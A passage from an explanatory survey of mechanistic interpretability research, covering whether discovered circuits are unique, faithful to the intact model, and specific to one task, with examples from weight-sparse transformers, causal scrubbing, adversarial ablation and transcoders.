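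The other edges may also interfere. Circuit B passed its test with everything else set to zero, but in A's complement it runs alongside about 30,000 other edges. Many of these receive abnormal signals because A is missing. Adding edges to a sufficient circuit can make it fail, as the discussion of monotonicity showed. DiscoGP rewards circuits whose removal reduces the model to chance performance, so it tends to select edges whose removal causes this kind of failure.

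An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by removing only the edges of A that are not in B. If the model recovered, the shared edges would be the main reason for the failure. If it still failed, interference would be more likely.

In either case, A and B are not independent routes like those in an OR gate. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that several mechanisms are already active in the normal model, unlike the dormant backups involved in self-repair. Their sufficiency tests show that several sets of edges can each do the task when isolated, but not that the model runs several complete mechanisms in parallel.

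### The same copying task with different words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges perform the same computation. In their copying task, the prompt has the form "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for a word, and the model must continue with D. They built five sets of prompts that all followed this rule. Four sets drew words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common in the model's training data, and the fifth, a control, sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

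Comparing edges alone would suggest that the models specialise by word frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, 27% of the edges in a set of runs appeared in all five circuits, compared with 74% in the smallest model.

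But the circuits worked well on each other's prompts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also measured what each circuit adds to the edges shared by all five conditions:

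transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on its own condition.

A transfer efficiency of 100% means the added edges help every band equally. In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own band and 73.3 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. The other models scored between 81% and 96%. The paper describes the added edges as those selected for only one band. However, the gains match the entire gap between the shared core and the full circuits, and the paper reports that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the core. The result still shows that a circuit found with one set of words works nearly as well with another.

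The strictest version of the core, the edges found in all five conditions, kept between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Including every edge found in at least three of the five raised this to at least 99% in all the models above 70 million parameters. The important edges tend to recur, but a single run can miss some of them, so keeping only the edges that appear every time can exclude ones that the computation needs.

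In another experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models therefore seem to represent the answer in the same form whether the words are rare or common.

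As a positive control, the researchers checked whether these tests could detect circuits that were not interchangeable. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating the attention heads in the later layers disrupted only the copying, and ablating the MLP blocks there disrupted only the memorised answers. The tests detected this difference in all six.

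| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Accuracy on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, separate runs | 0.79 | About 99.9% |
| Different rules | 0.21 | 57.7% |

The control is much simpler than a pretrained model, where two mechanisms may share many components. The frequency study is also limited because it treats an edge as the same edge at every token position, so its test can't detect when two bands use one edge at different positions.

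A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several circuits can capture the same computation. They leave open whether the models also contain several independent routes.

### Keeping only the selected edges

Differences between circuits can disappear if the test also keeps edges outside the circuit. Suppose a search selects one outgoing edge from a head. An edge-level test keeps that edge and ablates the head's other outgoing edges. A source-level test keeps all the head's outgoing edges because it treats the whole head as part of the circuit.

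Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the edges that appeared in all five conditions. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the source-level test. In the largest model, it was about 97%, compared with about 12% in the other test. The source-level result is valid for claims about which components matter, but it is weak evidence that the listed edges are sufficient, since thousands of unlisted edges may be contributing. The source-level test also makes an incomplete core look complete, so a researcher who used only that test might never discover that the circuits differ.

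### Several computations under one name

The evidence so far concerns different circuits for prompts that seem to need the same computation. Rai and colleagues studied the opposite possibility, that one circuit combines several computations. They first deliberately mixed two tasks: addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B.

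| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well as each of them on its own task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search can return only one circuit, so it combines the edges needed for all the prompts. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a dataset involves a single mechanism.

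The same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the prompts' complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, an IOI prompt might mention three people instead of two, or replace the names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise in the test scores. The study covered 136 pairs in three models.

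| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. If both circuits contain 5% of the edges, circuit size can't explain the difference, though it might in the word-frequency study. The effect can be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

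Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall proportions may not hold for other tasks. The noise estimate comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include variation between repeated searches. Some circuits may have failed because the search happened to miss an edge, particularly where the shortfall was small.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, it would help to separate the prompts before averaging their scores. Rai and colleagues propose a way to do this without labelling the prompts:

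1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these long lists of marked and unmarked edges to 20 numbers per prompt, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using k-means clustering.
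5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group and test every circuit on all the groups.

Rai and colleagues chose the number of groups using a statistical criterion when they mixed different tasks, and set it to the known number of variants when they mixed variants of one task.

In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The IOI circuits worked on IOI prompts and scored near zero on most of the others, and the sequence-completion circuits did the reverse. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks. But the method found seven groups for two tasks, and some of the divisions within each task had no clear meaning, so finding separate groups is not enough to show that the model uses separate mechanisms.

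Within tasks, the method did best on the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into groups made up mostly of their own variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. The circuits were less clear-cut. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and, more weakly, in a fifth, while random groups produced a visible division in two. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing, which seems right given these results.

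### Testing each circuit on the other's prompts

Two circuits with low overlap may be two versions of one computation or two different computations. Running each circuit on the other's prompts helps distinguish these cases. For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues give the median overlap for each outcome.

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | On the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Different frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Nearly as accurate on average |
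| Variants where both circuits transfer | 0.54 | Both work |
| Variants where one circuit transfers | 0.55 | One works |
| Variants where neither transfers | 0.45 | Both fall short |

The frequency-band circuits have the lowest overlap but are largely interchangeable, while variants with higher overlap sometimes fail to transfer in either direction. Overlap is almost the same whether one or both circuits transfer. The numbers come from different models and search methods, so we shouldn't compare them too closely, but overlap is still a poor guide to function.

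The transfer test can also mislead. A mixed circuit passes on both sets of prompts because it contains both mechanisms. If circuits fail to transfer, the search may have cut too many edges. Repeating the search on the same prompts helps check for this by showing how much the results vary. The positive control included this check, and its circuits failed on the other rule's prompts but not on new prompts for their own rule.

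Chen, Jin and colleagues tested their IOI circuits on the same kind of prompts, so we don't know whether those circuits perform one computation or several. A useful test would change the prompts so that counting how often each name appears no longer gives the answer. If the three-edge circuit only counts names, it should fail on these prompts, while a circuit that uses other information might succeed.

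### Whether a circuit needs to be unique

Chen, Jin and colleagues maintain that circuits are meaningful and causally relevant even if they aren't unique. That is reasonable for a claim about what a set of edges can do. A circuit that passes a sufficiency test can do the task under that ablation, even if another circuit also passes. But one successful circuit can't support the stronger claim that the model uses these edges instead of others.

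Méloux and colleagues suggest that the importance of uniqueness should depend on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to predict or change the model's behaviour, several explanations may be equally useful. If the aim is to understand how the model reaches its answer, they suggest using stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues' account of IOI has some of this additional evidence, because they also altered the position and name signals separately.

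Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three separate searches and keeping only the edges that most of them select. This removes many edges selected by chance, but not an edge that a search method always selects for no good reason. The overlap penalty is a stronger check. A researcher who thinks an edge is essential can penalise the search for selecting it and see whether a circuit without that edge still works on the full range of prompts.

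## Can a small sufficient circuit misrepresent the intact model?

A circuit can pass a sufficiency test by doing the task differently from the intact model. The three-edge IOI circuit, which probably only counts names, is a likely example. A recent dispute about transformers with very few connections shows how a search can produce such circuits and which tests can expose them.

### Training a model to have small circuits

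In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models whose neurons can each use only part of it. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of entries they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability.

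The circuits in these models use much smaller units than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or one entry of the residual stream that a block reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The models learned Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each offer two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They pruned the model separately for each task:

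1. Give every node an adjustable number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is positive, the node stays on. Otherwise, fix its activation at its mean over the training data.
2. Run the model on the task and calculate the loss, which is the cross-entropy on the right answer plus a small penalty for every node kept.
3. Adjust τ by gradient descent, using the slope of a sigmoid in place of the on-off step's.
4. After training, search for the number of nodes that just reaches a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
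5. Rescale and shift the circuit's logits to improve its calibration.

Gao and colleagues say they don't know whether the last step is justified in general. They also tuned the settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

One study compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Sparse weights alone may not produce this result. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) deleted weights from a vision transformer after training, and the model's circuits became slightly larger. The two studies used different kinds of model, but they suggest that a network has to be sparse during training to develop small circuits.

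### Two circuits small enough to read

The circuit that closes quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

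The researchers also ran the necessity test, and performance fell sharply. The drop makes a complete second route unlikely, but it doesn't show that the nodes do the same thing in the intact model as in the circuit.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two, provided better evidence on that point. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. This is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average falls as the list gets longer. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. At 20 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.1 and a flat list with one averages 0.05. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, the same as the flat list's.

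Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and would mistake flat lists for nested ones when an earlier comment contained unmatched brackets. The unpruned model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Predicting an unexpected failure of the intact model is much stronger evidence than a low loss in the pruned one. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and they manually removed or rescaled some nodes. They did not run this kind of check on the other circuits behind the 16-fold figure.

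### A replication with mixed results

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows program repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names (a simplified version of IOI), and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the first two tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but comparing them with the intact models revealed several problems.

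The Fellow first changed the pronoun task into nonsense, so that the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with a probability of about 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. Nonsense tasks could also serve as a baseline, because a circuit no smaller than the ones the same search finds for them is only weak evidence of what the model has learned.

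Another circuit left out an important attention pattern. In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, so averaging over all the words gave mainly information about the name.

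Some nodes also took on new roles. In one pruned IOI circuit, a node's activation at the last word indicated the gender of the first name, and the node lowered the logit of "him" accordingly. In the intact model, its activation at that word did not depend on the first name. A second node was active on men's names in the intact model, but in the circuit it was active on women's names, with the opposite sign. Interpreting either node from its behaviour in the circuit would give a false description of the intact model.

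The last experiment tested generalisation. During pruning, the two names in every IOI prompt had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The intact model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on the same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The Fellow then ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, while others, pruned with identical settings, generalised much better.

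### The normalisation shortcut

Part of the problem comes from the final normalisation step, which amplifies whatever is left when pruning shrinks the residual stream.

For example, suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else in the stream has a size of 10 at right angles to that direction. After normalisation, the signal for the right answer is

3 / √(3² + 10²) ≈ 0.29.

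If pruning keeps only two of the ten nodes and reduces everything else to a size of 1, the signal becomes

0.6 / √(0.6² + 1²) ≈ 0.51.

The two nodes now seem to do better than all ten did in the full model. With the original divisor, their signal would be only 0.6 / 10.44 ≈ 0.06.

When the Fellow froze the divisors at their values in the intact model, the pruned circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The Fellow had tuned the pruning settings once per model and reused them for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference. Freezing the divisors prevents a circuit from reaching a low loss by changing them, but evidently a circuit can still misrepresent the intact model in other ways.

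### What the replication leaves standing

The replication used different tasks and training data from Gao and colleagues and did not test their circuits. It mostly replaced nodes with zeros rather than means because zeros gave smaller circuits. The Fellow later suspected that means would have produced more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed around 100 nodes even to choose a pronoun.

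The results cast doubt on the pruning method rather than on sparse training. Some evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) used a language model to describe when individual weights matter, then checked the descriptions on new text. The descriptions passed this check for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5% to 9% in two dense ones. The bracket predictions also still hold. The 16-fold difference is less certain, because nobody knows how much of it would remain if the pruning method rejected unfaithful circuits.

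### Choosing what to remove

Gao and colleagues considered the objection that mean ablation can put a model into unnatural states, and argued that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for an ablation chosen in advance, but a search tries many ablations and keeps the ones that help.

The errors from two removals can cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of +2, +3 and −3, a search can discard the last two together because the output stays at 2, even though removing either one alone changes it by 3. In a large graph, there are an enormous number of combinations of removals whose errors might cancel. If the search rewards only the right answer, the errors don't need to cancel exactly, as long as the remaining error favours that answer.

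Experiments on untrained networks show how much selecting weights can achieve without training them. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), networks with random weights reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits after the researchers set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. They used a trained copy of the network to decide which weights to keep. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues instead learned which weights to keep. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained only the scores. A subnetwork of a large random network matched ResNet-34, a smaller trained network, at classifying photographs.

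Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of working well, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is roughly

(1 − q)^S.

If each subnetwork has a one-in-a-billion chance of working (q) and only 40 weights can be switched on or off, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, subnetworks (S), and about 1,100 of them should work. The formula gives only an intuition, because it treats subnetworks as independent although they share weights. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) found the same effect in language tasks. Subnetworks of a randomly weighted transformer reached 98% and 92% of the performance of trained translation models on two datasets, although the subnetworks used pretrained word embeddings.

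A mask is therefore a set of learned parameters, even though each one can only be 0 or 1. The comparison with language model circuits is limited, because the random networks contained millions of weights that could be kept or removed, and selecting a 30-node circuit involves far fewer choices. Those choices may still be enough to fit the nonsense task, since choosing 30 nodes from 10,000 takes about 290 bits of information and the task required only one distinction among ten names. The model already represented the gender of those names, so pruning only had to connect that gender to two unusual words.

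### Replacing values that should be interchangeable

One remedy is to test an explanation of the circuit as well as its list of parts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) starts with a hypothesis that states what each important node computes. It then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

- An important node receives its activation from another prompt on which it should compute the same thing.
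- Inputs that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive values from a random prompt.

The procedure applies these rules recursively from the output back to the input, so a single run can combine signals from dozens of prompts. In the quotation circuit, for example, the node for the type of mark could take its value from any other string that opens with a double mark. If the value also depended on something the researcher had missed, performance should fall.

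Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A general hypothesis about two of its attention heads and the inputs they use preserved 88% of the performance, but a more detailed one covering all three important heads preserved 72%. The standard account of induction in a two-layer language model preserved only 35%, and a revised version with more routes preserved 86%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path-patching results show a similar gap between the standard account and the model.

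The method can still pass a false hypothesis. If the model has components that oppose a simple rule, randomising them may make the rule work better than it does in the intact model. Irrelevant inputs to the same node share one random prompt, so two signals that always cancel will continue to cancel. The method also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and that even replacing irrelevant nodes with random values instead of means was much harder. One of the creators of causal scrubbing later wrote that few researchers had adopted it, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. The same researcher doubts that realistic models can be explained faithfully, and the group that created the method stopped working on interpretability a few months after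 publishing it.

### Removing the rest in any combination

Another approach requires the circuit to work no matter which parts outside it are on or off. In the example with +2, +3 and −3, the +2 component alone passes when the other two are absent. It fails if an adversary restores only −3, because the output falls to −1. Under this requirement, all three components belong in the circuit. This is the monotone property discussed earlier: adding parts to a sufficient circuit never breaks it.

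*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) checks combinations at random. It divides a model's weights into many simple parts and trains a second network to estimate each part's importance g, from 0 to 1, on a given input. It then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1. An unimportant part can therefore be anywhere from fully off to fully on, and any combination can occur.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary that adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. They divided a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active parts, then looked for the parts that predict "her" after "The princess lost", with and without the adversary.

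| Treatment of all other parts | Probability of "her", 6-part circuit | Probability of "her", 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All on (intact model) | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Ablated together | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Ablated by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Ablated by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to interpret. One route carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun might follow. The circuit passes the ordinary test and even the random one, and it also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But it omits the parts that normally suppress other predictions. Using random ablation during the search produced a 14-part circuit that failed just as badly against the adversary. One likely reason is that random amounts tend to average out, so opposing contributions still roughly cancel.

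A second example shows how a pruned circuit can react differently from the full model to the same ablation. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Removing a group of attention parts in layer 1 reduces this to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed those parts from their 158-part circuit and ablated everything outside the circuit together, the probability stayed at about 1. When the adversary controlled the parts outside the circuit instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the intact model's 0.015.

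An adversary can also be too strong. Given enough steps, it can combine many tiny, normally harmless effects into a large error, and the circuit would have to include nearly the whole model to resist it. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition holds up reasonably well against 20 steps, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the intact model, but the divergence reaches 40.2 after 320 steps. They have no firm rule for how much resistance to require, though they suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the ablations researchers plan to perform. This is sensible, but it makes faithfulness depend partly on what the decomposition is used for.

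Testing circuits on new kinds of prompt takes much less work. It exposed the wrong pronoun rule and confirmed the account of bracket counting. However, these tests can only distinguish competing explanations that predict different outputs for the new prompts. Replacing "princess" with "lady" did not distinguish them, and no prompt can distinguish two algorithms that give the same output on every possible input. Comparing the circuit's activations and attention patterns with those of the intact model also takes little work, and would have revealed the missing attention step.

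### Circuits built from learned features

The same question arises when the nodes are features that researchers have learned from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε.

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly the feature is active, and ε is what the features do not capture. Sparse feature circuits use these features as nodes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains that they can also include ε as an "error node". Gao and colleagues object that such circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Some of a faithful circuit's performance may also come from the error nodes, which have no interpretation.

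Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, go further by replacing part of the computation. They use transcoders, which read an MLP block's input and predict its output through sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to that layer and all later ones, which avoids listing the same feature again at every layer. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have reimplemented the method and reproduced many of its findings. These replications are useful, but they could share any bias built into the method.

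Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder can predict the right output by the wrong method. In the example, the original network calculates the absolute value of each input number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder normally learns these two operations. But when one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder memorised it, learning a feature that recognised the input and produced its whole output at once. It did this because one active feature is sparser than three, even though the original network had memorised nothing. Training the transcoder to match how the network's output responds to small changes in the input mostly fixed the problem.

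Cross-layer transcoders have an additional incentive to skip steps, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The researchers built a network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

with each input equal to 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer check the two XORs, for example with ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 only if a is 1 and b is −1. A neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both XORs are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A transcoder trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps.

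The cause is the sparsity penalty, which increases only a little when an already active feature writes to more layers. If the feature writes equally strongly to N layers, a common version of the penalty grows with √N rather than N, so the penalty for writing to four layers is only twice the penalty for writing to one. Activating new features at the later layers would increase the penalty more.

Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted word came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder.

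The two tools can therefore support different conclusions about the same prediction. Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model has memorised the text. The per-layer graph contains general features for present-tense verbs, which combine with features for words about selling. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the prediction changed to "selling", and a similar change occurred in an invented licence. This supports the per-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true circuit. The per-layer graph could also include steps that the model doesn't use.

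The researchers propose a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to. In a discussion of the work, someone who had tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. A more direct check is to ablate the connection between the two layers in the original model. The toy network can no longer compute the answer after this ablation, although the cross-layer circuit implies that it should make no difference. The same experiment is harder in a language model because the intermediate signal shares its part of the residual stream with other signals.

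## Do different tasks use separate circuits?

A model that can do many tasks could have a separate circuit for each, or it could build its circuits from shared parts. Researchers call a model modular if its tasks use largely separate circuits. One test is whether two tasks' circuits have a low overlap. Another is whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than others. The specificity gap puts a number on the second test:

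specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it after ablating another task's circuit.

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition from 90% to 30%, while removing another task's circuit lowers it to 80% on average. The gap between the two drops is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. Low overlap between circuits is not enough to show that two tasks use separate circuits, because two circuits for the same task can also have few edges in common.

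Circuits may share parts because several tasks need the same step, such as copying a word from the prompt, or because every task depends on some general processing.

| Organisation | Overlap between circuits | Effect of ablating one task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Low for all pairs of tasks | Harms that task only |
| Reusable parts | High for tasks that need the same step | Harms the tasks that need the step |
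| General processing | High for all pairs | Harms every task |

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for reusable parts in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads. They compared the IOI task with one in which the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. The model's answer was always one of the three colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time.

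Path patching showed that the colour circuit works much like the IOI circuit. Some heads detect the repeated word ("pencil"), and mover heads copy a word to the output. The main difference is that the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour circuit uses three "content gatherer" heads to collect information from the question and steer the mover heads towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

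The IOI and colour circuits share 25 heads. Four more appear only in the IOI circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the overlap is 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

The IOI circuit's inhibition heads are also active on colour prompts, but they attend to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Replacing their output with values from another prompt slightly improved the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues therefore adjusted four heads to act as they would in the IOI circuit, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence of a reusable part than the overlap between the circuits, because the same group of heads performed the same function in a task where they normally fail to do so.

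The two tasks were chosen for their similarity, though, since both involve picking one item from a list. In GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, so different tasks don't always use the same heads. But that comparison covers only one unrelated task, and the study did not treat MLP blocks as part of the circuit.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, describes two similar findings. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied operations that edit strings of symbols. Similar operations had overlapping circuits, and the researchers could represent more complex edits by combining circuits with set operations such as the union, which keeps every part of both circuits. A union that works suggests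 that the parts are useful outside the task they were found in. However, a union is also larger than either circuit, so it should be compared with other circuits of its size.

### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani object that none of these studies can distinguish a shared algorithm from general processing, because a component that every task needs will appear in both circuits of any pair. They tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and treated attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components.

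1. Score every component on each of 1,000 prompts, using EAP-IG or relevance patching, and keep the top 10% as the circuit for that prompt.
2. Build the task's circuit from the components that appear in at least half of the single-prompt circuits.
3. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.
4. Repeat step 3 with the circuits for the other five tasks, and with a random control of the same size from outside the circuit.

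They measured reuse as the share of each single-prompt circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged across prompts. They measured necessity as how much more accuracy the model lost when they ablated the circuit than when they ablated the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy. They then repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the units.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
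|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points), zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap (points), mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Each task's component circuit contains mostly the same heads and blocks from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The 5.4-point gap for relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

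Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception. Its exclusive components accounted for 95% of its accuracy, but ablating them reduced the other tasks' accuracy by only 25%.

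All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads commonly do when they have no information to move. Another attends to the words that matter for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. These 17 look like general-purpose components, as Li and Subramani suggest, although they did not investigate what the MLP blocks do.

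### How MLP blocks affect the result

Some of this overlap is unavoidable because Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, compared with 208 heads. EAP-IG's top 10% is 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 85%. Ablating nearly all of the MLP blocks would probably ruin any task, whichever two remained, so the specificity gap would be close to zero even if the neurons inside the blocks were highly specialised.

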